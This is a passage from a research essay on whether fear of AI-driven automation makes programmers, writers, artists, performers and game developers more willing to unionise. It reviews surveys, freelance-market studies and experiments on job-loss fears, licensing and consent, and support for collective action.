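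In the same survey, 62% had a favourable attitude to using AI in their work. Stack Overflow presents this as an improvement, but Vaillant and colleagues cite 77% from the 2023 survey, when far fewer developers had used AI. The two questions may not have covered the same people, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Developers were also less happy at work than the year before. 33% said they were not happy, 22% said they were happy, and 45% described themselves as "complacent". Stack Overflow attributes this to innovation and uncertainty, but the effect of AI cannot be separated from that of layoffs, pay or other causes using these figures.

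Even with 30,903 responses, the Stack Overflow survey is subject to self-selection. Our World in Data, a research and data website, points out that respondents choose to take part and that Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own channels. Many developers now ask an AI the questions they used to look up on Stack Overflow, so the survey may be losing some of the heaviest AI users. The trend would still be informative if the same kinds of people took part every year, but the number of responses fell from more than 49,000 in 2025. Surveys about AI may instead overrepresent AI users. A 2026 survey of 7,258 web developers, excerpted in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*, warns that it probably attracted people who already use AI and care about it.

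### Beginners and experienced developers

Developers often say that AI threatens beginners most, but beginners do not seem to be much more afraid than senior developers. Vaillant and colleagues found no link between years of experience and the belief that ChatGPT would cause layoffs (p = 0.832). Their survey of 207 people could have missed a modest difference, but probably not a large one. Similarly, in a survey of 8,500 people worldwide described by HR Dive, managers and executives were more concerned about technology changing their roles than professional and hourly workers were.

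Beginners have good reasons to worry. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in American payroll data that employment fell among the youngest workers in occupations exposed to AI, but not among experienced ones. Guizani and colleagues describe a further danger for juniors who do get hired. Juniors usually learn by programming in pairs, asking colleagues questions and reviewing code with more experienced developers. If they ask AI instead, they may get an answer faster but miss the explanation of why the team built its software a certain way.

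This is an argument from a position paper, not a measured effect. It fits some evidence from Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), which reports that early- and mid-career developers may turn to AI first, while experienced developers still start with technical documentation. However, only 1% of respondents used AI alone, which means few beginners can have stopped consulting other sources altogether.

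Senior developers have some interest in protecting entry-level jobs. One of Vaillant and colleagues' respondents argued that companies would stop investing in new developers and later run short of experienced engineers. But that shortage would raise the pay of those who remain. A senior developer who worries about juniors is also not afraid for her own job, so her concern does not satisfy the first premise. She might vote for a union out of solidarity, but a campaign can rely less on solidarity than on fear of losing her own salary.

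### Developers who see an opportunity

Many developers think AI has improved their work. In Vaillant and colleagues' survey, 73% of respondents said ChatGPT had improved their productivity and 76% said it had improved their job satisfaction, mainly by reducing repetitive tasks and the time needed to write code. One of Pan and colleagues' interviewees used to spend up to a day learning enough about an unfamiliar technology to write a single function, and could now ask AI for the function and test it. Another no longer had to wait for an on-call colleague to reply.

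Some also expect AI to help their careers. In the 2024 survey, 38% thought ChatGPT and similar tools would create valuable opportunities for them, almost as many as the 41% who thought they would have to adapt and learn new skills. The technostress study's "opportunity" group of 29 people is weaker evidence, because it includes some who only thought AI could not replace the important parts of their job.

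The share of Stack Overflow's survey respondents who worked in an organisation of one rose from 3.9% to 10.5% in 2026. The company sees this as an opportunity and suggests that AI agents now let developers run a business alone, which may be true of some of them. However, it also reports that the overall share of freelancers, contractors and self-employed people stayed about the same, so part of the increase could come from freelancers describing their situation differently. Other respondents may have gone solo because they could not find a job. Those who work as independent contractors have no right to form a union under the National Labor Relations Act.

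Developers can like AI and still resent how their employer uses it. An organiser who campaigned against AI itself would alienate many of the 62% of developers who view it favourably, and probably a larger share of daily users, 71% of whom view it favourably. Developers could support a campaign over deadlines and workloads without disliking AI. That campaign would still have to compete with developers' individual plans, since 79% want to improve their AI skills.

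### Whether using AI reassures people

Makridis found that frequent users of AI are more afraid of losing their jobs than occasional users. The pattern held in most of the four waves of Gallup data, which cover American workers in all occupations, but not for frequent users in well-managed workplaces.

In *The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears*, a fuller version of the research, Makridis (2026) estimates that frequent AI use raised perceived risk by about 3 to 12.9 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. Among workers who felt most strongly that their organisation cared about their wellbeing, the increase was up to 9 points smaller, which could remove most or all of it. Management made little difference to the fears of people who rarely used AI.

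AI use itself may not cause the extra fear among frequent users, but neither occupation nor a naturally anxious personality can easily explain it. Frequent users tend to work in jobs that AI can do more of, and a programmer has more reason to worry than a nurse. But Makridis allowed for trends in each industry and occupation, and also compared the same workers at different times.

The employer's behaviour is harder to rule out as an explanation. Gallup found that 23% of employees in organisations that had adopted AI thought they were likely to lose their job to AI or automation within five years, compared with 18% of all employees. If a software company tells its staff to use AI every day and announces a reorganisation the same month, its developers will use AI more and fear for their jobs more, even if the tools themselves do not frighten them. Following the same developers over time does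 not remove this problem, because their AI use and their employer's plans changed together. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) gives managers a central role in whether employees take up AI, which makes this explanation more plausible.

Fear may also lead people to use AI. A developer who expects layoffs has good reason to become better than their colleagues at using the new tools. The frequent users of 2026 are also a different group from those of 2023, since their share of employees grew from under 10% to over 27%.

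Similar doubts apply to the finding about management. Good managers may calm their staff, as Gallup suggests, but employees may also feel well treated because their company is growing and plans no layoffs, in which case they are less afraid because their jobs are safer. Organisers would want to know which is true, because reassurance that depends on how a manager behaves could disappear with the first round of layoffs.

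In *Substance or Spectacle?*, Ford (2026) used a December 2022 Pew survey of American workers to study how experience with AI affects people's view of their own risk. About 71% expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally, but only 40% expected a major impact on themselves. Ford compared how closely these two beliefs were linked among heavy and light users of AI. The link should be stronger among heavy users if using AI makes the threat feel more real, weaker if seeing its flaws reassures them, and the same in both groups if people simply tend to think themselves safer than others.

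The link turned out to be stronger among heavy users of AI. People who expected a major impact on workers generally were more likely to expect one on themselves, by about 51 percentage points among heavy users and 41 among light users. But Ford treats a "major impact" as a concern, when some respondents may have expected a good one. ChatGPT was also only two weeks old at the time, yet 35% of the sample counted as heavy users of AI. Most of them must have been thinking of older kinds, such as recommendation systems, which do not write code.

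*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Gallup. It found that American workers saw, on average, a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, whether or not they used it at work. The difference may partly arise because a small group of very worried users has little effect on an average. If an extra 4% of AI users thought their chance of losing their job was 90% instead of 20%, the average for all users would rise by only 2.8 points. Hartley and colleagues also compared users with non-users, while Makridis compared frequent users with occasional ones.

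None of these studies found that people who use AI more are less afraid, so employers have little reason to expect training in the tools to reassure developers. The people who use AI least may be at greater risk of losing their jobs. Revell reported Gallup data in which 62% of laid-off workers had used AI once a year or less. Makridis's figures show that about half of all employees used it that rarely by early 2026, so infrequent users were only moderately over-represented among those laid off. The gap was wider in technology, where infrequent users were three times as likely to have lost their jobs as regular users. The infrequent users may have worked in teams that companies were cutting for other reasons. But if the pattern is real, the developers who are most afraid are also the most likely to keep their jobs, and so to still be employed when a union calls a vote.

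## What writers, artists and performers object to

Programmers mostly complain about what AI may do to their jobs. Many writers, artists and performers also object to how companies built it. They believe AI developers used their books, pictures, voices or faces, without permission, to make products that now compete with them.

The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports that 59% of 258 published novelists surveyed in early 2025 said they knew AI companies had trained models on their work without permission or payment. The children's illustrator Chris Haughton asked the image generator Midjourney for "a squirrel in the style of Chris Haughton" and got one, according to Publishers Weekly, and one of his book covers appeared 88 times in a single dataset. The Scottish actor Briony Monroe believes the makers of Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated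 actress, used her likeness, and The Stage reports that she is pursuing a case.

### Consent, credit and payment

Creative workers want consent (a say in whether a company may use their work or likeness), credit (their name on the result) and payment. A company can meet one of these demands without meeting the others. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects royalties for British writers, surveyed 13,574 of its members about AI training. Publishers Weekly reports that 91% made permission a condition for using their work, 87% credit and 96% fair payment.

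Typing Haughton's name into an image generator credits him in a sense, but he gets no fee and has no say. Payment without consent would also leave many people dissatisfied. In a January 2026 survey by the Association of Photographers, a British professional body, 98.4% of respondents wanted compensation for past infringement by AI companies, but 89.9% had no interest in licensing their pictures for training, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026).

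Even consent, credit and payment together may not protect performers from losing income. Suppose a voice actor earns £4,000 for recording a game and accepts another £3,000 for a digital replica, a computer-made likeness of her voice. The studio then uses the replica in three sequels, with her name in the credits, instead of paying her £12,000 to record them. She agreed, was credited and was paid, but she is £9,000 worse off than if she had recorded the sequels herself. She would have done better to limit her consent to one game or charge for each use. But neither would help a second actor who loses a minor part to the replica, because the studio doesn't need his consent to use her voice.

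Performers and employers also disagree about what counts as a performance. SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, objected that video game companies wanted to protect performers only where one performance matched one character, although several people often contribute to a single character. It also reported that the companies regarded movement performers' work as "data". On that view, the companies would not need consent from a stunt performer whose movements animate a monster.

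Performers can refuse to be scanned, an option writers don't have for books they have already published. In December 2025 Equity, the British performers' union, asked members whether they would refuse digital scanning on set to secure protections from AI. According to the law firm Wiggin, they overwhelmingly said they would. But the vote only tested support, and The Canary points out that it would not have legally protected anyone who refused.

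### Lost income, reported and expected

Most surveys of creative workers come from organisations that represent them, and so have an interest in showing harm. These four cover different professions and years:

| Survey | Respondents | Loss already reported | Loss expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Writers' Council, January 2024 | 787 writers, illustrators and translators | 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators had lost work | 65% of fiction writers and 57% of non-fiction writers |
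| University of Cambridge, February–May 2025 | 258 novelists | 39% had lost income | 85% |
| Jiang and colleagues, October 2025–January 2026 | 378 visual artists | 54% had lost income | – |
| PetaPixel, January 2026 | 600 photographers | 58% had lost work | – |

More than twice as many novelists expected to lose income as had already lost some. The Cambridge study's author, Clementine Collett, explains that most authors cannot live on their novels and rely on side jobs such as copywriting and translation, which AI is taking. The losses so far are therefore not evidence that AI novels are outselling human ones. Novelists who lost this side work lost it in much the same way as the translators at the agency, whether or not a model was trained on their fiction.

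The Society of Authors, a British trade union with 12,500 members, ran the first survey in the table, which the European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024) describes. The survey was also open to non-members, so at most 6% of members answered. The photographers' survey reached 20% of members. People who have lost work are more likely to answer a survey about losing work. If no other member had lost any, the 58% of responding photographers who had would make up only 12% of the membership. The true figure is presumably between 12% and 58%.

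Some of the sponsors' claims are also careless. Association of Photographers' *Brave New World?* (2026), a press release, states that photographers' income is "down by 142%". That figure is the rise in the average loss that members attributed to AI, from £14,400 in February 2025 (1854 Photography, *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves*) to about £34,900 a year later. PetaPixel reports that respondents' income rose by 10%. Photographers can lose commissions to AI and still earn more from other work.

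The same caution applies to the joint report that the photographers, the Society of Authors, Equity and two other British organisations published in January 2026. According to Publishers Weekly, it states that AI has already reduced the earnings of 86% of authors surveyed. That is more than double the Cambridge figure, and close to the share of novelists in the Cambridge study who only expected a loss. The report's figures for translators and illustrators are identical to those from the Society of Authors' survey two years earlier, so they are not evidence of conditions in 2026.

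In *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed artists without the backing of a professional body and checked that most respondents were artists. They found even stronger feeling, with 99% disliking generative AI and 85% never using it in their work. But they recruited through the first author's network of artists and told people the survey was about AI's effects at work, which they acknowledge probably attracted critics.

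In *Four in five creators worried about AI-generated music competing with human-created music*, Moore (2026) reports that 79% of more than 2,630 members of PRS for Music, a society that collects royalties, were worried about this competition. That share was only five percentage points higher than in 2023.

### Evidence from freelance markets

Online marketplaces record what clients post and what freelancers earn, so their data can show losses without relying on opinions of AI. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises several studies of this data. Demirci and colleagues found that postings for writing and coding jobs that AI could do fell by 21% compared with more manual work, and that postings for image creation fell by 17%. Hui and colleagues found that freelance artists lost work and earnings after image generators appeared. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) notes that top-rated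 freelancers in occupations exposed to AI did no better than others and may have done worse.

Translators seem to have lost jobs more than they have cut their rates. *AI and jobs* (2025), a research review, describes a study of Google Translate in which translators' earnings fell but their rates changed little.

Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, compared ChatGPT conversations with postings on the freelance marketplace Upwork. Between early 2023 and early 2025, postings for content writing fell at more than twice the rate of postings overall. Over the next year, content writing's share of postings fell by another 0.57 percentage points to 1.27%, a loss of almost a third. Art and illustration lost about a ninth of its share over that year, while video and animation gained about a sixth. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, and neither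 company would want to be seen to destroy freelance work. This makes their figures for writing more convincing than their suggestion that clients will keep hiring people to deliver finished products. Video and animation may have gained share only because video generators were less advanced than text generators.

These studies support the writers' and illustrators' claim that AI is taking commissions. However, they cannot show how many of the lost jobs would have gone to the survey respondents, or whether the lack of consent affected the losses.

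### A model trained only on licensed work

Adobe (2024) stated that it trains its generator, Firefly, only on content it has permission to use. Even if this is true, and everyone whose pictures went into a similar model had agreed and received a fee, a publisher could still use the model to make a cover for which it would otherwise have paid an illustrator £800.

Licensing would end the complaint about theft, but not the complaint about competition. GEMA's *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI*, which presents research for the music industry's collecting societies, counts unpaid use of creators' work and replacement by AI output as separate losses. Licensing fees would compensate for replacement only if they were high enough, and there is a reason to expect that they would not be.

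In a hypothetical market of 1,000 illustrators, a company needs the portfolios of any 100 to build a model. Once the model exists, every illustrator, including those who refused, loses £5,000 a year in commissions. An illustrator who expects 100 others to sign might as well accept £200, because refusing will not save her commissions. The company pays £20,000, and the illustrators lose £5 million a year. They could demand a much better price if more than 900 of them refused together, so a right to consent is worth far more to a group than to an individual.

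Many writers seem open to acting as a group. In the Cambridge survey, 48% of novelists wanted an industry body, such as a writers' union or society, to handle AI licences, the most popular option. About 81% of the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society's respondents would also welcome collective licensing, though the society has an obvious interest in that answer. Unlike the union the designers might form at their studio, a licensing body negotiates with AI companies over the use of past work, so it does not need recognition from an employer. It also has no say over whether publishers commission new work.

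Some performers' demands go beyond consent. Fortune (2026) describes SAG-AFTRA's proposed "Tilly tax", a fee that would make a synthetic performer cost as much as a human one, even if the character did not resemble any real person. The union had already won rules on consent and pay for replicas of its members. The tax is meant to protect jobs, so the objection behind it would also apply to a fully licensed model.

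Licensing would also do little for artists whose clients no longer trust them. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) argues that people who commission art online pay partly for the assurance that a particular artist made it. If buyers cannot tell who made a piece, honest artists have to prove that they did. One of Jiang and colleagues' respondents had started recording the creation of most pieces for fear of being falsely accused of using AI. Labelling AI work might help, and 96.1% of the photographers wanted it to be mandatory.

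Creative workers could win the argument that training AI on their work without permission is theft and still lose their commissions. Licensing might slow these losses by making AI more expensive, but otherwise creative workers have the same objection as translators and programmers, which is that AI does their work for less money.

### Creative workers who use AI willingly

A third of the novelists in the Cambridge survey used AI, mainly for tasks they did not consider creative, such as looking up information. The novelists objected to AI doing the writing, and 97% were "extremely negative" about it producing whole novels. Similarly, Interspace Music's *Uppbeat Creator Report 2026* (2026) found that nearly 60% of 1,792 musicians, YouTubers and other creators were willing to use AI tools, but only 6.7% considered fully AI-generated content acceptable.

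People who choose to use AI argue that it lets them make things they could not otherwise afford to make. One solo game developer in Germany told the Game Developers Conference that some projects are too big for one person with a few freelancers, and that "it is worse to NOT make the game". If the game would not be made without AI, using it takes no commission from anyone, although the finished game may still compete with games made by paid artists.

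People who use AI can still have the other objections. Adobe's *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) found that 90% of one enthusiastic group considered AI positive for their work, but 68% were concerned about copyright. Adobe sells AI tools, so it had little reason to exaggerate that concern. In *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), 21 of 30 Bangladeshi freelancers used generative AI, and 13 of those 21 also said it was replacing human work. One designer said a logo used to take three to five days and AI could now make one in 15 minutes at most. Freelancers in that position can hardly stop using AI while their competitors continue.

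Salaried artists may have even less choice. Jiang and colleagues found that artists whose superiors encouraged AI tended to be formally employed, while those whose clients or bosses discouraged it were mostly freelance or dealt directly with clients. One respondent's former boss had said that "employees who want a future in this company need to embrace Ai". Salaried artists can blame an identifiable employer, as the second premise requires, and are more likely than freelancers to have the legal right to unionise. But although 38% of respondents worked in an industry that had a labour organisation, only 12% belonged to one.

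### Game developers

Game studios employ artists, writers and programmers together, often in permanent jobs. The Game Developers Conference (GDC), a trade event, surveys people in the industry every year, more than half of them in North America. GDC's *2024 State of the Game Industry* (2024) surveyed more than 3,000 developers, and GDC's *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026) surveyed more than 2,300 people. The 2025 figures come from GDC's *2025 State of the Game Industry* (2025).

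| Year | AI's impact on the industry: positive (%) | Mixed (%) | Negative (%) | Game workers should unionise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 21 | 57 | 18 | 57 |
| 2025 | 13 | 51 | 30 | 58 |
| 2026 | 7 | 30 | 52 | 82 (US only) |

GDC asked about the impact AI "will have" in 2024 and the impact it is having in later years, and it warns that changes to the 2026 survey make comparisons difficult. But GDC contacted more marketers, investors and support staff for that survey, and people at marketing, publishing and support firms use AI more than those at studios. The new sample is therefore unlikely to explain such a large rise in hostility.

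Artists were the most negative in 2026, at 64%, but programmers were close behind at 59%. In Stack Overflow's survey, by contrast, 62% of developers had a favourable attitude to using AI in their work. The questions differ, and a programmer can find AI useful and still think it harms games. When GDC asked what guided people's decisions about using AI, the main objections were the source of the training data, energy use and the risk to jobs. Game programmers may have adopted some of their artist colleagues' objections, which would make it easier to organise both in one bargaining unit.

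The union figures do not show that hostility to AI raised support for unions. Between 2024 and 2025, the share with a negative view of AI rose by 12 points, while support for unionising rose by one point. The rise to 82% in 2026 came when GDC stopped offering "maybe" as an answer. Among American respondents in 2025, 60% had said yes and 22% maybe, a total of 82%.

Layoffs are a more obvious reason than AI for game workers to want a union. A third of American respondents in 2026 had lost a job in the previous two years, and 88% of respondents who had been laid off supported unionising. Only about 6% of respondents affected by layoffs said their company had given AI or automation as a reason. In 2025, developers who had lost their jobs in the past year were no more likely than others to be concerned about AI.

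## Whether fear of automation makes professionals want a union

Between 2024 and 2025, game developers became much more hostile to AI but hardly more favourable to unions. Comparisons like this cannot show whether fear of automation makes people want a union, because pay, politics and layoffs affect both the fear and the interest in unions. An experiment can come closer by giving randomly chosen workers a reason to be more afraid and then comparing their interest in unions with that of other workers. Few such experiments exist. *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (Golin and Rauh, 2023) reports the most relevant one, in which fear had a probably real but small effect on interest in unions.

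### From fear to a union card

In *Rethinking Industrial Relations* (1998), the British scholar John Kelly drew on research into protest movements to try to explain why workers with similar complaints sometimes organise but usually do not. Under his mobilisation theory, workers must see their situation as unjust, not just unpleasant. They must blame someone who could have acted differently, normally the employer, and believe that acting together would work. They also need leaders to put the grievance into words, persuade colleagues and hold them together when the employer resists.

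Suppose the 100 designers at the games studio learn that an image generator will take over part of their work, and 60 of them fear for their jobs. If two-thirds of those 60 think the plan is unjust, two-thirds of that group blame the studio, and two-thirds of those who blame it believe a union could change the plan, only about 18 designers hold all three beliefs. They need 30 signatures to petition for a union election. If a persuasive colleague raises each share to four-fifths, the number rises to about 31, which is just enough. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Kelly considered leaders so important.

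Only 6% of respondents to the Ipsos survey thought workplace AI would mainly benefit workers, which suggests that many Americans already expect an unfair division of the gains. It is less clear whom they will blame. For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind, where he works. People who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more likely to think the political system "rigged", especially if they valued their work for its purpose, company or status more than for its pay. They may blame their employers too, but someone who mainly blames politicians can express that by voting instead of joining a union. Golin and Rauh cite suggestive evidence from the political scientist Nicole Wu that workers blame immigrants and foreign workers for jobs lost to machines.

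People's belief that unions work seems easier to change. Simmons (2024), in *Could Sharing Facts About Unions Revitalize the Labor Movement?*, describes an experiment by Robb Willer and Jonne Kamphorst of Stanford University with 1,430 Americans. Of these, 89% underestimated how much union membership adds to lifetime income, and 97% overestimated union dues, which average just over 1% of pay. Participants who saw the correct figures expressed 11.6% more interest in joining a union than those who did not. But the income and dues figures describe union members in general, so a senior programmer could reasonably doubt that they apply to her.

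In *Worker-Organization Goal Misalignment and Support for Collective Action* (Burns and Kraus, 2025), some participants read about conflicts between workers and managers, some read about how unions and personnel departments handle complaints, and some read both. Among non-managers under 40, those who read both were more favourable to unions than those who read only about conflict. In an earlier round with a wider range of ages, the differences between the groups fell just short of statistical significance, and reading only about conflict made older participants less favourable to unions. An organiser who tells staff that management plans to replace them, but not what a union could do about it, might therefore make some of them less favourable to unions.

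Even workers who believe in unions have alternatives to joining one. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving a failing organisation (exit) and complaining to change it (voice), and argued that loyalty makes people slower to leave. Joining a union is an organised and fairly demanding kind of voice. The designers could instead move to another studio, retrain for other work, or stay and keep quiet.

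Professionals could also press their employers in less demanding ways. KQED's *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs* (2026) describes a petition that members of the Alphabet Workers Union delivered in July. Many more people signed it than a minority union could bring out on strike. One technology worker told LeadDev, a website for engineering managers, that his employer became more open about contracts and severance after staff merely discussed unionising.

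Workers who want a union may have good reason to keep quiet about it. *Labor Market Tightness and Union Activity* (Pezold, Jäger and Nüß, 2023) cites a study of union elections in 2016 and 2017 in which 41.5% of employers faced a charge of breaking labour law. A charge doesn't prove that the employer broke the law, but a worker deciding whether to sign a union card has to consider that risk before any ruling is made.

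### What happened when researchers made workers more afraid

In March and April 2022, Golin and Rauh surveyed 4,284 Americans aged 24 to 54 who were working or looking for work. They first asked participants to estimate, from 0% to 100%, their chance of losing their job or failing to find one within ten years because of automation, robots and AI. The average answer was about 35%. About 18% of participants saw no risk, and 3% were certain this would happen to them.

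A computer then randomly assigned half the participants to a control group, which received no further information. The other half saw their own guess beside a figure for the risk in their occupation, which appeared in red if it was higher than their guess and in green if it was lower. Half of this informed group read that the figure came from expert economists at the University of Oxford, and the rest read that it reflected the opinion of people in similar jobs. Both descriptions referred to the same data, because Oxford economists had analysed a May 2020 survey that asked workers about their own risk, and the figure was the average answer in each occupation. Golin and Rauh needed a figure that would change people's beliefs, and they do not defend it as a forecast.

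The size of the shock is the figure a participant saw minus the participant's own guess. A translator who guessed 20% and then saw 60% received a shock of +40 points. A colleague who guessed 80% and saw the same 60% received a shock of −20, which was good news. Participants then stated how likely they were to join a union, or to stay in one if they already belonged. Golin and Rauh estimated an equation of roughly this form, in percentage points:

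Stated likelihood = a + b × (1 if the participant saw a figure, otherwise 0) + 0.066 × shock + c × own guess + other characteristics

The other characteristics include occupation, industry, region, earnings, personality and existing union membership. The coefficient on the shock means that learning of a risk 100 points higher than expected raised the stated likelihood of union membership by 6.6 points. If the effect is linear, the translator's 40-point shock would raise hers by 40 × 0.066, or about 2.6 points, for example from 45% to about 48%.

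The effect seems to be nonlinear. When Golin and Rauh grouped participants by the size of the shock, bad news of up to 50 points raised the likelihood by 2.8 points, and worse news raised it by 9.3 points. Good news had no effect. The translator's 40-point shock falls in the milder group, so both methods produce about the same estimate for her. But for a 75-point shock, the linear estimate would be only 5 points, about half the grouped estimate. Shocks that large were relatively uncommon, because most people's guesses were closer to the figure for their occupation.

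The news did not make people more likely to say they would retrain or change occupation. But in the control group, people who feared automation more were more likely to plan to retrain, change occupation or join a union. The link between fear and retraining in that group probably reflects personal traits, such as how adaptable people felt, so polls in which frightened workers are keen on retraining or unions may overstate the effect of the fear itself. Golin and Rauh did not ask about moving to another employer in the same occupation, which is the kind of exit most open to a programmer or designer. Makridis found in his Gallup research that workers who came to think their job was at risk were more likely to look for another one.

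Bad news also increased support for government action. A 100-point shock raised support for more spending on the poor by 9.5 points, and raised the tax rate participants favoured on robots' income. Some people who fear AI may therefore press for benefits and taxes, which they can do without confronting an employer.

The union result may be due to chance. It is one of 20 separate outcomes, of which one or two would normally look significant by chance, and an index combining the intentions to join a union, retrain and change occupation showed no effect. Worse news had a larger effect, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but another experiment would be more useful than further analysis of this one.

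Participants also did not have to act on their answers by paying dues, signing a card that a manager might see or voting to strike, and most would have had no union at work to join. An increase of 2.6 points in stated likelihood therefore does not mean that 2.6% more workers will become members.

The survey also took place about seven months before ChatGPT appeared. Workers in the arts and law were among the less worried then, while those in computing and mathematics were the sixth most worried of 22 occupational groups, behind food service, transport and factory workers. Fear has probably grown since. Workers surveyed by Hartley and colleagues put their two-year risk at 20% on average. If that risk stayed the same for five successive two-year periods, the ten-year risk would be 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), nearly double the 2022 figure of 35%. By Golin and Rauh's linear estimate, an increase of 32 points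 would raise the stated likelihood of joining a union by only about 2 points. Few people calculate their risk this way, and the two surveys asked different questions, but the result suggests that even a very large rise in fear would not by itself greatly change attitudes to unions.

### Experiments since ChatGPT

Later experiments studied AI more directly, but looked at political attitudes and petitions rather than interest in unions. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) tested whether using ChatGPT frightens people. In July 2023 they gave 1,041 working-age British adults, all with ChatGPT accounts, three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging two arguments and answering questions about a difficult text. They encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

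Participants who used AI in the experiment were no more likely to expect it to take their job. They were 5 to 8 points more likely to think AI beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to see it as a threat or want the government to limit it. Yet they also became more supportive of state retraining programmes and placed themselves further to the political left. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that they expected to do well themselves but worried about other people. Such concern might lead someone to support a colleague's union, but in the experiment it mainly raised support for government help.

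That experiment lasted about half an hour and used a 2023 chatbot. Makridis found more fear among frequent users over several years, during which the tools were much better and employers were also reorganising work around them. The two results are compatible, because a worker can enjoy using AI for an afternoon and later become afraid when her manager asks how many people the team still needs.

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues tested whether political arguments about AI would move people to act. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Participants read an invented politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation, or read nothing. They could then sign one of three Change.org petitions, which took similar positions.

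The pessimistic statement, which predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, made people 6.7 points more likely to say that politicians should intervene, but had no significant effect on their willingness to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced that willingness by 3 and 3.5 points. An employer who gives staff a hopeful or balanced account of AI might therefore slightly weaken a union campaign, while an organiser who stresses the danger may persuade people without making them more willing to sign. However, none of the statements made participants think their own job was at greater risk, so the experiment tested general arguments about AI more than personal fear. Two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

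About 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% signed one on the website. Some of the gap was due to inconvenience, because the link came at the end of the survey. Still, only about one in 14 of those who said they would sign did so, and signing a petition is far easier than defending a signed union card to a manager.

### How many technology workers say they want a union

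Technology workers already express a lot of interest in unions. According to KQED, the AFL-CIO's department for professional employees has surveyed them since the early 2000s. Blind, an anonymous discussion app for employees, ran two other surveys. Dice's *Union Fever at Tech's Biggest Firms is Weak* (2019) describes the earlier survey, of 2,985 people, and Voronoi, a data chart site, presents the later one, of 1,901.

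| Year | Survey | Answer | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | AFL-CIO | Supported unionising their workplace | 33 |
| 2016 | AFL-CIO | Supported unionising their workplace | 59 |
| 2019 | Blind | Believed they needed a union (Amazon, the highest company) | 39 |
| 2024 | Blind | Would join a union if their company offered one | 67 |

AI cannot explain the rise of 26 points between 2004 and 2016, which ended six years before ChatGPT came out. The rise in Blind's surveys is probably larger than the figures suggest, because the 2019 figure is for the most enthusiastic company and the 2024 figure is for all respondents. Layoffs may have contributed to that rise, since large technology companies began repeated rounds of them in late 2022. Blind's users may also be more dissatisfied than their colleagues, and people can want to join an existing union without wanting one enough to create it.

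Support in the 2024 survey was highest at Intuit, General Motors and Oracle, and lowest at Tesla, DocuSign and Google. The survey covered 34 companies with an average of only 56 respondents each, so a typical company's figure could be wrong by about 13 points in either direction even if Blind had chosen the respondents at random. The ranking is therefore of little use for deciding where to start a campaign.

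The exact level of support is uncertain, but it is many times the 3.7% of American computer and mathematical workers who belong to a union. Some of the gap exists because few of these workers have had a union to vote for, and others are undecided. In a 2024 report, the Economic Policy Institute found that American workers had become much less likely to oppose a union at their workplace, but that the most striking change was the growth in the share who were unsure how they would vote. These workers, whom the Institute calls the "union curious", matter because organisers usually want about 70% of staff signed up before a campaign becomes public. That is well above the legal minimum, to allow for supporters who drop out once the employer responds.

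Technology workers can also want a union for reasons unrelated to their job security. Google DeepMind's staff in Britain launched their bid for one in May 2026 over military contracts (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*).

### Why well-paid professionals often bargain alone

Jennifer Dorning of the AFL-CIO's professional employees' department told KQED that in the early 2000s technology workers generally believed they "could do better on their own". This was probably true for some of them. *How Does Wage Inequality Affect the Labor Movement?* (Biasi, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using a model adapted from work by the economist Daron Acemoglu and co-authors.

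In this model, most members of a union are less productive than its stars, and they vote for a pay scale that moves money from the stars to themselves. They can do this only while the stars stay. Suppose a senior engineer's work is worth $200,000 a year to her employer. A rival would pay her $230,000, but moving would cost her $40,000. She will stay for anything above $190,000, so the union can hold her pay as much as $10,000 below what she produces and share the difference among her colleagues. If the rival's offer rises to $250,000, she will stay only for $210,000 or more, which is more than she produces, so the union has nothing to share and cannot keep the group together. In symbols, if η is what she produces now, Aη is what she could earn elsewhere and e is the cost of moving, the union can survive only while (A − 1)η is no greater than e.

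In the model, the firm makes no profit, so a union can only redistribute money among workers. A real union can also win money or job security from the employer, which is an important reason to join, and the senior engineer would share in those gains. The model is therefore better at explaining why she might oppose a flat pay scale than why she would oppose, say, a rule that the company must consult staff before replacing them with AI.

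Biasi and colleagues tested the idea in three settings. They asked 182 union organisers which of two imaginary factories they would rather organise. Both factories paid everyone $40 an hour. Workers at the first could all earn $48 elsewhere. Workers at the second could earn the same on average, but some could earn much more and others much less. About 67% of the organisers chose the first factory. Only 37% thought it would be hard to get workers there to agree on pay, compared with 84% for the second. The organisers were also more likely to build a campaign at the second factory around issues other than wages. Protection from AI could be such an issue at a software company, since a designer and a machine-learning engineer might agree on it even if they couldn't agree on a pay scale.

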